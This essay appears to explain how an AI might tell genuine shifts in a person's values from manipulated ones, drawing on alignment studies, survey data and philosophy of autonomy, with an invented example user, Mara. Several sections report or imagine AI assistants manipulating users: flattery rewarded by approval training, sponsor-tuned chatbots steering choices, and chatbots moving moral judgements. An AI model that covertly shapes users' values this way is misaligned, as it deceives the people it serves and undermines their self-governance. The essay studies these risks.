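# Telling Genuine Changes in Human Values from Manipulated Ones: What an AI Should Update On

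## What it means for an AI to follow values that change

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want and care about. Its methods mostly start from evidence about people as they are now, such as what they choose, what they ask for and how they rate an AI's answers. But people's values change. Someone who ate meat without a thought at twenty may believe at thirty that it is wrong, and whole societies have changed their minds about slavery and divorce. An AI that serves people for years needs a way to keep up with such changes without following all of them, because flattery, pressure or deception can also shift people's values, and the AI itself may be the cause.

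### Basic terms

A *preference* is the ranking of options that a person's choices or statements show at a given time, such as curry over steak tonight. A *value* is something she cares about for its own sake, and it is more lasting and more general than any single preference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, draw much the same line between shallow preferences and the guiding principles that hold across situations. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use "preference" for everything a person wants and divide it into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers often conflict, so an AI that learns from one evening's choices may learn what a person wanted that night but miss her commitments.

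A *meta-value* is a value about how one's own values should change, or how they should combine with other people's. A person who says "I want to stay open to arguments about animals, but I don't want advertising to settle the matter for me" is stating a meta-value.

Engineers usually represent what a person wants with a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes. In *value learning*, an AI infers such a function, or something like it, from evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system looks for a reward function that would make sense of the person's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for chatbots, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Kanwal and Tran point out that both methods treat human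 preferences as a single objective whose authority stays the same over time.

Below, *influence* means any effect on what people come to value, good or bad. A *genuine change* is a change in someone's values that an AI should take into account; many authors call it "legitimate". An *adversarial modification* is a change that an agent causes for its own benefit by bypassing or subverting the person's judgement. Some changes fit neither description.

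### The dilemma

Suppose an AI fixes on the values people hold today. It then preserves their mistakes along with everything else. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of how this might happen even with an assistant that does update, only slowly. The model has three moving parts: the user's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values E that would suit the user's present circumstances. In its simplest version, with one user and one assistant, two equations govern the movement:

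dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The user learns from experience at rate w, which pulls V towards E, and the assistant learns about the user at rate λ. Because M averages over the user's past, conversation with the assistant pulls her back towards her earlier values with strength α. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, her values end up trailing them by a fixed distance of (v/w)(1 + α/λ), compared with v/w without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues set α and λ equal by default, so in this simple version the assistant doubles the lag. They also simulated a sudden, large change in circumstances. Users under weak influence from their assistants recovered quickly, while those under strong influence remained poorly adapted and kept using the assistants heavily, because user and assistant were both out of date.

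The model assumes that there is a correct set of values, that people left alone move towards it, and that nobody lies. Under these assumptions, making λ large removes the extra lag, by the formula.

Outside them, that fix creates the opposite problem. An assistant with a very large λ adopts whatever its user values now, even if a salesman, a political campaign or the assistant itself changed her values. It then serves the new values as diligently as it served the old ones. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that if alignment is judged by the satisfaction of expressed preferences, a system that respects people and a system that shapes their preferences to suit itself can score equally well. A middling speed of update doesn't help much, because it doesn't distinguish between causes of change. A slow assistant resists a change that follows a summer of hard thinking as much as one that follows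 an evening of flattery, and a patient manipulator still succeeds eventually.

So the AI has to sort changes by something other than their speed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which moral preferences an AI should be aligned to if they change over time. It argues that a system that misses legitimate changes will lose its user's trust, but may do well to ignore others.

### Ammann's argument

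The researcher Nora Ammann gave the most systematic statement of the problem in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, and a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*. The argument has three premises.

The opening premise is that human values are malleable. Ammann describes three ways they change. A new value can replace an old one, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian on moral grounds. A person can add a value while keeping the rest, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. Or she can refine a value she already has, as when she used to think honesty meant not telling lies and comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true statements. The main argument for this premise is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they have never considered, so they can only form a stance on those things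 by changing. Artificial wombs, if they arrive, will be one example.

Ammann disputes the idea that the stance was always there in latent form and experience merely unfolded it. A child who hates violence might grow into a pacifist, or into an adult who thinks a strong state is the only protection against bloodshed. If experience decides which, calling the result an unfolding adds nothing. Ammann also disputes the view that only shallow values change, in the service of deeper ones that stay constant. On that view, the man who learns to love poetry has just found a new source of pleasure. Ammann objects that anyone can posit a deeper, constant value behind any change, so the view fits every possible change and can't be used to predict which will happen.

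A reader of the essays raised a stronger version of this objection, arguing that a person's ultimate values include meta-values about how all her other values should change, and that these ultimate values are the ones she would not want to lose. This may be right, but it does little to solve the practical problem, because nobody can give an AI a list of ultimate values. The reader conceded as much by admitting that real people confuse ultimate values with instrumental ones and drift in both. The AI observes the values that change, so it still needs the rule.

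Ammann's next premise is that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. For example, a man suspects he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for weeks, and comes to love it. A woman comes to love it because a cult that venerates jazz used drugs and coercive persuasion on her. Most people would object to what happened to the woman, even though both end up with the same taste. Their objection is to the process, and could hardly be to the outcome alone, because a change in values also changes the standard by which the person would judge the outcome. This report later examines Ammann's own criterion, which is how far the person steered the process herself and could have corrected it. The premise requires only that there is a difference, and it allows for degrees and grey areas.

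The distinction is harder to apply than it seems in the example of the jazz lovers. Another reader observed that powerful people have shaped others' values for selfish ends throughout history, with jingoism as the obvious case, and Ammann agreed. Many of the values an AI would start from were shaped this way, so a test that looks only at new changes would leave them unexamined.

The last premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values change, and increasingly do. When Ammann made the argument, this premise rested largely on analogy with advertising, media and recommender systems, but there are now experiments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of short scenes on a nine-point scale. In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed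 four scenes with a chatbot instructed to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and four with a neutral chatbot. On average, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later, while the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the scenes discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed.

The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues report that their control analyses ruled out that explanation. They also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, since participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but this is thin evidence. A new rating for one scene is closer to a changed preference than to a changed value, and participants' views on how severely to punish the offender did not change in any consistent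 way. Still, on this evidence AI can move people's moral judgements for more than an afternoon, which is all the premise requires.

Ammann concludes from the three premises that an AI can fail both by causing illegitimate value changes and by preventing legitimate ones. The second harm is less obvious, since the person loses only something she never had. Ammann draws on political philosophy to argue that it still counts. A society that systematically kept people from exploring new values would be authoritarian, and, as John Stuart Mill argued, people who have often been wrong about what is right should protect their ability to change their minds. An AI could prevent legitimate change in an everyday exchange. For example, a man might ask his assistant what hobby to take up, and the assistant might optimise for the tastes he already has, so that he never comes across a hobby he would have learned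 to love.

These failures trade off against each other. Strict safeguards against manipulation tend to treat any change in values near an AI as suspect, so they will discard some genuine changes. A designer also cannot avoid this tradeoff by building an AI with no influence on people. Kanwal and Tran think that goal is implausible because whatever structures people's choices also shapes what they come to want.

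### Where suspect changes come from

The AI itself is one source of manipulated changes in values. This can happen without any designer intending it, if training rewards answers people like. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025 for several patterns, including users handing their moral judgement over to the AI. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers detected no case of the AI actually distorting a user's value judgements, but transcripts would seldom reveal one, since people whose values have shifted may never notice and have little reason to come back and complain. More worryingly, in a separate collection of conversations with user feedback, users gave higher than average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential to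 distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Third parties are another source, and they can act through the assistant. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 people who each chose an e-book. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a search page moved sponsored titles up the results, 22.4% of people picked one, about what would be expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of them reported any bias. An explicit warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a drop too small to rule out chance. The experiment measured a preference for books, so it doesn't show whether a sponsor could change a value as easily. Third parties can also bypass the assistant. If a propagandist changes a person's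 values directly, an assistant that learns her values accurately will learn the ones the propagandist instilled.

Values can also drift without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model learns people's opinions and repeats them back, people become more confident in those opinions, and the model is then trained on the strengthened versions. Each person mistakes her own repeated view for independent support. In the paper's mathematical model, the group settles on a false belief when the product of three numbers exceeds one: the weight training gives to each person's opinion, the weight each person gives to the AI's, and the number of people. With a hundred people, weights of just over a tenth each are enough. In records of real chatbot use, Qiu and colleagues found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of what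 users wrote after new GPT versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose over time. Their proof concerns beliefs about questions that have a true answer, so for values it supports only the weaker claim that such a loop could entrench whatever a population already holds.

Small effects of this sort matter because so many people use the same few models. Mor Naaman's team tested biased auto-complete on more than 2,500 people writing about issues such as the death penalty. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman says that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania."

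### Mara

The following example is invented, and later sections try each proposed test on it. Mara eats meat. An AI assistant plans her meals and orders her groceries. After a year with the assistant she holds that eating animals is wrong. She tells her friends so, and she leaves the meat dishes untouched. The assistant has to settle what goes into next week's order and, beyond that, whether to treat the new view as what Mara now values. Five histories could lie behind it:

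- *The arguments.* Mara asked for the best case on each side, read both, quarrelled about them with a friend who hunts, and changed her mind over several months.
- *The farm.* She spent a summer working with livestock. Nobody argued with her. She came home unable to see animals as food.
- *The flattery.* The assistant, whose training rewarded users' approval, praised every sympathetic remark she made about animals as a sign of rare moral depth. She came to depend on the praise, and the view grew with it.
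- *The company.* A firm that sells plant-based meat had paid to have the assistant tuned. It chose her recipes and her reading accordingly, and she never knew.
- *The injury.* She hit her head in a cycling accident. Her emotional responses changed afterwards, and the conviction came with them.

Mara says and buys the same things in all five cases. Most people would probably count the changes caused by the arguments and the farm as genuine, although the farm gave her an experience rather than reasons, and it may not be typical of other farms. The company's influence is a clear case of adversarial modification. The flattery is close to one, if "serves that agent" can cover a system that training has shaped to win approval. The injury served no one and was not a deliberate attempt to subvert her judgement, yet many would hesitate to call the resulting values Mara's own. Readers with firm opinions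 about meat can reverse the cases, so that Mara starts as a vegetarian and the company sells beef. A test of how values change should give the same answers in both directions.

An AI in this position needs a rule for deciding which of these changes to count, and it is unclear whether that rule can be simple enough to write down. One candidate is "Do what Mara would want if she knew more and had thought longer", which is roughly the idea behind the proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. This fits on one line, but someone still has to specify what counts as thinking longer, and that may take as much detail as specifying Mara's values themselves.

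## Telling a change of values from new information, noise and measurement effects

Before an AI asks whether a change in someone's values is genuine, it has to work out whether her values changed at all, because her answers can change while the values behind them stay the same. Ammann's *Premise one* (2023) argues that human values are malleable, and one reader suggested settling the matter by polling people at different ages. Such polls would certainly show answers changing, but that alone wouldn't show that values had changed.

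### Four explanations for a changed answer

A woman buys farmed salmon to spare wild fish. Then she reads an article saying that the farm feeds its salmon on wild anchovies, and she stops. She cares about wild fish as much as before and has only changed her belief about how to protect them. One way to test for this is to ask whether she would go back to farmed salmon if she learned that the article was wrong.

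Choices alone often can't separate a new belief from a new value. Suppose a diner gets 4 units of enjoyment from a steak, thinks there is a probability p that the animal suffered, and gives that suffering a weight of w units. She orders the steak when 4 is greater than p × w. With p = 0.2 and w = 10, p × w is 2, so she orders. She would stop if she came to think suffering more likely, so that p = 0.6, or if she came to care three times as much, so that w = 30. Either change alone raises p × w to 6, so her choice doesn't show which one happened. To tell the two apart, someone would have to offer her a steak from a farm where she accepts that p is 0.2. She will order it if only her belief changed, and refuse it if her concern for animals grew.

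Random variation can also explain why someone's answer changes. A man who thinks two charities are about equally good might pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday, when he is tired. Asking him repeatedly can show whether his values have changed, because random answers will scatter around his usual view, whereas a real change will last.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. A shopper may like a yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" and turn down the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat". One can test for this by presenting the same facts in different words, or in a different order, and seeing whether the answer changes.

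Finally, a person may come to value something new for its own sake. A girl practises the violin to please her father. At thirty, long after he has stopped caring whether she plays, she still practises and would hate to give it up. The test is whether she would still care about playing if it served no further purpose. The change should also last, show up however the question is worded, and remain after any false belief is corrected.

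These explanations can combine. The article might lead the salmon buyer to read about the sea and come to love the sea itself, and then correcting the article would no longer undo the change. A change can pass every test without being genuine, as Mara's new view of meat could whether argument or flattery produced it.

Alignment researchers seldom draw these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four heavily cited papers on training AI with human feedback, collected 576 papers that cite them, and closely read 94 that treated values as a central concern. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. A researcher who equates the two has to count every changed preference as a changed value. The choice of starting papers probably biased the sample towards work on preferences.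 However, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, also found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow or missing.

Smart and colleagues also report that 53% of the papers they reviewed treated values as static. That figure is less reliable, because the two annotators for each paper agreed on this question only 51% of the time, barely better than chance. They agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and 86% on whether it relied on preferences.

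### Separating noise from lasting change

Asking someone twice doesn't separate noise from lasting change, because either can produce two different answers. A third round of questions helps. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers the same survey question over the years. In the first, each person has a fixed baseline U, and the answer in round t is

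yₜ = αₜ + U + εₜ

where αₜ is common to everyone in that round and εₜ is a temporary disturbance. In the second, disturbances carry over into the next round:

yₜ = αₜ + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If the first model is right, a person's third answer should resemble her first as closely as her second. If the second is right, it should resemble her second answer more. (The version they actually fitted also gives each person a constant term in the second model, to allow for measurement bias.)

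They applied the method to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, which asked them of three groups of people roughly every two years. Of the 536 resulting datasets, the fixed-baseline model fitted better in 71% and the lasting-change model in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

Longer studies find more lasting change, but the changes are small on average. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used panels that ran for up to 36 years. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Lersch found evidence of lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change was common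 but generally small compared with the stable differences between people.

An AI that sees a single changed answer should usually wait before concluding that the person has changed. It can't identify the exceptions from the surveys, because a small average shift can include a few complete reversals. Many of the survey questions also concern behaviour, such as whether the respondent keeps a gun at home. Even a lasting shift may come from a lasting new belief, so persistence rules out noise but doesn't establish a change in values.

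### The kidney study

*Moral Change or Noise?* looked at shorter periods and at choices of the kind an AI might learn from. Vijay Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people and asked them to attend five sessions, which took place about two days apart on average. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking habits. The researchers analysed the responses of the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 people completed all five.

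The researchers repeated six of the pairs twice in every session, shuffling the order of the features and of the patients each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features favoured different patients. Some of these departures happened within a single session of about 22 minutes, so they are unlikely to reflect moral growth. But they weren't purely random either, since people were less consistent on pairs that were difficult by their own standards, and when they weighed more features.

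The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then compared the models' predictions for the same 10,000 random pairs. Predictions from a person's models matched less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people's models became simpler over time, with more weight on the most important feature. Other people's models kept using many features, and the weights changed a good deal between sessions.

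To see how much this would affect an AI's predictions, the researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how steady their answers were and how steady their models were. They compared the 153 people who were less steady on both with the 147 who were steadier on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Both tests mixed the sessions together, so they show that these people were harder to predict in general, which noise alone could explain.

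In a further test, a network trained on one session predicted later ones. For the unsteady group, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three out of four cases. When the network was trained on the first session, the estimated error rate started at about 24% for the unsteady group and 14% for the steady one, and rose about twice as fast for the unsteady group.

The study's design rules out some competing explanations. Participants had the same facts each time a pair was repeated, so they could not have learned anything new about those patients. Shuffling meant any effect of the layout would add noise instead of pushing answers consistently one way. Even so, Keswani and colleagues could not say which shifts an AI should follow. A woman who weighs six features in the first session and two in the last may be tired, or she may have worked out what matters to her. A man who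 keeps changing his weights may have no settled view yet, or he may think such serious decisions call for judging each case afresh. Their choices would look the same under either explanation.

The researchers conclude that an AI needs evidence of people's reasons as well as their choices. But people may not describe their reasons accurately. When people who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, those with the steadiest answers tended to report being influenced by more features than their choices indicated.

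### Asking as an influence

Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes an experiment, published by Barbara McNeil and colleagues in 1982, in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read the results as survival rates: of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Other respondents read the same results as death rates, for example that 10 of 100 people die during surgery or soon after it and nobody dies during radiation. Of those who read survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read death rates. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

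No one in this experiment changed their mind, since each person read only one version. But a pollster who used the first wording in spring and the second in autumn might report that a quarter of the public had come to prefer radiation.

In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect of wording on choices to the effect of perspective on how things look. A plate seen from the side casts an oval image, but the viewer still sees a round plate because the visual system corrects for the angle. People don't automatically correct for wording when they choose. There may also often be no true preference behind their answers in the way there is a plate behind the image. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people frequently construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, and conclude that "elicitation is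 itself an intervention in preference formation". The effect can also outlast the question. In some of the experiments they cite, people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

This evidence mostly concerns preferences. Respondents in both groups of the cancer experiment presumably wanted to live, and nothing suggests that they made up that value on the spot. Construction probably matters most for unfamiliar questions, such as who should get a kidney, where a person has had no reason to form a view. An AI would also have the most reason to ask people about those questions.

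An AI that asks people what they want also influences them. If an assistant asks its user every week whether she still minds eating meat, it may harden her view or wear it down. Silently watching her choices would influence her too, since the assistant still picks the options she sees. The assistant can do better by varying the wording and treating conflicting answers as a sign that she has no settled preference yet. But if it can choose the wording after learning which answer each version gets, it can get the answer that serves its goals and report it as her preference.

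### Do terminal values ever change?

Philosophers and alignment researchers often call what a person values for its own sake her *terminal values*, and what she values as a means her *instrumental values*. The reader who told Ammann that people would not want to lose their ultimate values, including their meta-values, was denying that terminal values change, or at least that they should. On this view, if someone changes her mind about how to organise society, her old opinion was never a terminal value. Other defenders add that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to care about, so learning facts can change only instrumental values. If they are right, an AI could in principle learn people's terminal values once and never need to update them.

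Neither argument shows that terminal values stay the same. A committed pacifist wants to remain one, but a war may still lead him to give up pacifism. Facts may not entail a value, but experience can still cause someone to adopt one, though whether it does depends on the case.

The objection's best cases are examples of moral learning. Suppose a man wants all people to flourish but believes that foreigners hardly feel pain. He works alongside some, sees that he was wrong, and starts to care about them. His existing concern for people and his corrected belief explain the whole change. It is harder to explain in this way why a farmer's son who always knew that pigs suffer, and never minded, one day starts to mind. He has learned no new fact about pigs. A moral realist, who thinks there are facts about what matters, could reply that the son has discovered such a fact. But then changes in values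 would be changes in belief, and an AI would have to know which moral beliefs are true to apply the belief test.

Religious conversion can change a person's values, or only his beliefs about how to get what he already values. A man who starts to pray because he now believes in hell, and who would stop if he lost that belief, has changed how he tries to stay safe. Another convert loses his faith after twenty years but goes on caring for the poor, whom he had ignored before he converted. His belief may have started the change, but his concern no longer depends on it.

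Parenthood is the hardest case for the objection. A new mother values her particular child, who did not exist two years ago. A defender could say that she always valued loving relationships and has merely found another, but then she should be willing in principle to exchange her daughter for a child who would give her a slightly more loving relationship, and hardly any parent would. The defender might reply that she already had the value in conditional form ("if I have a child, I will care about that child"), but this describes a disposition to acquire a value. Most people would crave heroin if they took it for long enough, but that does not mean they value it now.

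Survey evidence adds little here. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists becoming a parent among the life events that may change adults' values. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes German data on how important family was to people at different ages. In the early 1990s data, its importance peaked at around thirty and had fallen by about sixty, while in the 2004 and 2008 data it stayed fairly steady after the peak. These age patterns don't isolate the effect of having a child, and family can also matter more to someone for practical reasons.

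Meta-values also appear to change, which counts against the remaining claim that some meta-value stays fixed while everything beneath it changes. A woman may think at twenty that scripture should settle what she cares about, and at forty that her own reasoning should. A defender of the claim can posit a higher meta-value by which she approved the switch, but that one could change too. A meta-value general enough to survive all these changes, such as "I should have the values I would approve of", gives an AI little guidance, because she approves of different things at twenty and at forty.

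## What makes a change of values a person's own

Suppose Mara's assistant has ruled out new information, noise and wording as explanations, and her values really have changed. The assistant still has to determine whether the change is her own in a sense that warrants updating on it.

Since the 1970s, philosophers have asked when a person governs herself, which they call *autonomy*, and when others may fairly blame her for what she does. Few of them focused on changes in values, so their tests don't always fit. But each test is definite enough to apply to Mara's five histories: the arguments, the farm, the flattery, the company and the injury.

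### Approval after the change

The easiest way to tell whether a value is a person's own is to ask her whether she endorses it. Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known version of this idea, beginning with a 1971 article on free will. People have desires about their desires. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt called the wish for a particular desire to move you to act a *second-order volition*. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he also required the person to be "wholehearted" about it. Applied to values, this means a value is a person's own if she wants it to govern what she does and has no reservations about that.

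The test does separate some cases. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) contrasts two addicts who will take their drug whatever they think about it. One is glad of his craving and the other fights it, and on Frankfurt's view only the glad one has made the craving his own. Similarly, if Mara comes out of hospital gagging at the smell of bacon, the aversion is her own when she welcomes it but not when she wishes she didn't have it.

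The other four Maras all approve of their new view, so they all pass. The test may even favour the wrong one, because a Mara who has argued with a hunter for months may still feel drawn to his side, while the flattered Mara has no doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* surveys critics of Frankfurt, some of whom object to wholeheartedness on similar grounds. They argue that people who inherit conflicting traditions are often ambivalent, and that this hardly makes their decisions less their own.

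The main objection is that a manipulator can instil the approval along with the value. A hypnotist who can make someone want a thing can presumably also make him want to want it. Frankfurt accepted this, replying that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). His only further condition is that the person's attitudes fit together reasonably well, and a careful manipulator would ensure that too.

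Appealing to approval also leads to a regress. If Mara's approval makes her value her own, something should make that approval her own, and each further layer of approval would need another. Frankfurt answered that the series stops when a person commits herself and sees no reason to deliberate further. This sensibly describes how people finish making up their minds, but it offers little protection against an assistant that flatters, because flattery works by removing reasons to deliberate.

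Talbert defends Frankfurt's side with a case in which manipulators give a woman called Beth the values of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if Beth then hurts someone out of malice, her victim can reasonably resent her, because the malice is real and she acts on it, wherever it came from. This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't follow that an assistant which had served Beth for years should now help her plan a murder, or even treat the new values as the ones she really holds.

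Part of the thought still applies. After the change, the present Mara is the only one the assistant can serve. If it keeps ordering beef out of loyalty to who she was last year, it is overruling her. Even in the case of the company, her present approval may well settle what the assistant should order next week, without settling what it should conclude about her values or whether it should encourage them.

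### Approval before the change

A manipulator can't reach back and tamper with what someone thought last year. That makes earlier approval look like a safer test: a change counts if the person approved of it before it happened. (Her earlier self may of course have been the work of an earlier manipulator.)

Whether this helps depends on whether she must have approved of the result or of the process. A year ago Mara enjoyed meat and had no wish to give it up, so if she must have approved of the result, none of the five changes counts, and an assistant that applied this rule would keep acting on everyone's old values. A more plausible rule requires that she approved of the process. Then the arguments count, since she asked for them. The farm counts if she went there prepared to have her mind changed, but is doubtful if she only needed a summer job. The flattery, the sponsorship and the accident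 don't count, because she never agreed to them.

Even this version would forbid much of education. A nine-year-old boy who hates reading doesn't approve of the lessons that will make him love it. Exempting children wouldn't solve the problem, because adults also learn to care about things through courses they objected to taking. We could instead ask what the boy would approve of if he understood what reading has to offer, but he may be unable to understand that until he has changed.

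L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) made this difficulty famous. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul's imaginary example is becoming a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say it is marvellous, but they are judging it with the values of vampires. The real example is having a child. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and parenthood may replace the values she uses to decide. The change can look irrational by her old values and like the best thing she ever did by her new ones, and neither standpoint is neutral. Paul suggests that one can still choose such an experience in order to find out what it is like and who one will become. Choosing for that reason is a kind of advance approval, but what is approved is the discovery, so it is little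 evidence that the result is good.

Agnes Callard argues that people can play an active part in acquiring new values. She calls this *aspiration*, which she defined in an interview with 3:AM as "rational value acquisition". We now care a great deal about some things that once didn't matter to us. If outside forces alone caused that change, Callard argues, we had no agency in it. Often, however, a person has worked towards a value that she at first only partly understood. Callard calls her reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they rest on a dim, anticipatory grasp of something good. A student who suspects that there is more to opera than she can hear buys a ticket, hears a little more, and has a slightly better reason to buy the next one. Her approval can grow with her understanding rather than coming all at once at the start.

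Aspiration is a convincing example of a change that is a person's own, but it is a poor general test because too many acceptable changes lack it. Mara wasn't aspiring to anything on the farm. She wasn't exactly aspiring when she read the arguments either, since she asked for both sides and might have ended up more comfortable with meat. Aspirants are also easy to exploit. Someone who only partly grasps why something is good can't easily judge whether her guide grasps it at all. The flattered Mara, trying to deserve the praise for her moral depth, would probably say she was aspiring.

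### The history of the value

In 1995, Alfred Mele devised the standard case for looking at how a person came to have their values. Cyr quotes Matt King's version in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly at her teaching and research. Beth is an equally talented colleague who finds other things more fulfilling and does only the work she must. Their dean wants more out of Beth. He has psychologists find out what motivates Ann, and neuroscientists then implant Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase whatever competes with it. The two women now have the same priorities, and both fully support their way of life when they reflect on it. Yet only Ann's devotion seems to be her own. No test of present attitudes can distinguish the two women, because nothing in their present psychology separates them.

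In 1991, John Christman proposed a test of whether a desire is a person's own, based on how the desire developed (quoted in Mele 1993, *History and Personal Autonomy*). By this test, the desire is her own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

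Mara's changes through argument and through farm work pass the test. The company's influence fails, at least if she would have objected had she discovered that it was choosing her reading. She would probably have resisted the flattery too, at least out of embarrassment. The injury is harder to judge because nobody can resist brain damage by reflecting on it, but she would at least have been suspicious of the conviction if she had watched it arise from a head wound.

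However, the person doing the resisting still has the old values. Suppose an employer moves a bigot to a team of people he despises, and he gradually comes to respect them without noticing. If he had noticed, he would have stopped it. On Christman's 1991 test, his respect isn't his own, which is the same problem that education raises.

Christman later changed the test. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes the newer version, in which a value is a person's own only if she wouldn't be alienated from it after reflecting on it critically and at length, in light of an adequate account of how she came to hold it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons* quotes Christman as saying that alienation "involves feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it". The reformed bigot now passes the test, because he is glad he changed even after learning how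 it happened.

An assistant could run this test by telling Mara about the sponsorship and seeing what she does. She might drop the view in disgust. She might also be furious with the firm and still refuse meat, because some of what it gave her to read was true. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* lists such cases as a difficulty for historical tests, because a person can endorse a desire while rejecting the way someone forced it on her. It seems right to let Mara keep her conviction after full disclosure, but less right to say that it was already her own while the firm was hiding its part in it.

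Weimer's deeper objection is that Mara's response to the story depends on her present psychology, which a thorough manipulator has already altered. If the new Beth learns what the dean did, she may say she is better off for it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise thinks that hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement. When an AI supplies the "adequate account", its framing can also affect the person's response. The same medical odds look different as survival rates and as death rates, and the same year with an assistant can be described as manipulation or as patient encouragement.

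On Mele's own test, as Weimer sets it out, a person is *compelled* to have a value, however she reacts to it, if it arose in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing her values rationally, revising them, and identifying with some of them after informed reflection. There are two exceptions. The bypassing doesn't matter if she arranged it herself, and the value may still be authentic if she has, or once had, other values that would support it, provided those did not also come from unwanted bypassing.

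Beth fails this test, as she should. Mara also fails it after her injury, assuming she can't shake off the conviction, even though nobody manipulated her. The lack of a manipulator makes no difference because *bypassing* accounts don't mention one, as *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out. If Mara had cared about animals for years before the accident but ignored the feeling at mealtimes, the second exception would apply and the conviction could be hers.

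Surprisingly, the view Mara formed from the firm's chosen reading appears to pass Mele's test. The firm chose what she read, but she did the reading and thought about it, so it is unclear that anything bypassed her capacities. Nothing prevents her from shedding the view if she comes across good reasons to. The same is true in the flattery case, so neither value is compelled. Mele's test describes just one way in which a value can fail to be someone's own, so a value that passes may still fail in another way. The ways an assistant is likely to mislead people are mostly ones the test doesn't cover.

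A later condition of Mele's, about moral responsibility, has the same limitation. Someone isn't responsible for an act if she had a long-standing system of values, for which she was responsible, that ruled out even wanting to do such a thing; if manipulators suddenly and radically transformed those values without her consent; and if her old values no longer give her any means of holding back. Mele's example is a very kind woman who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. Because the condition requires a sudden change, it doesn't cover gradual manipulation like the company's, which took a year in Mara's case.

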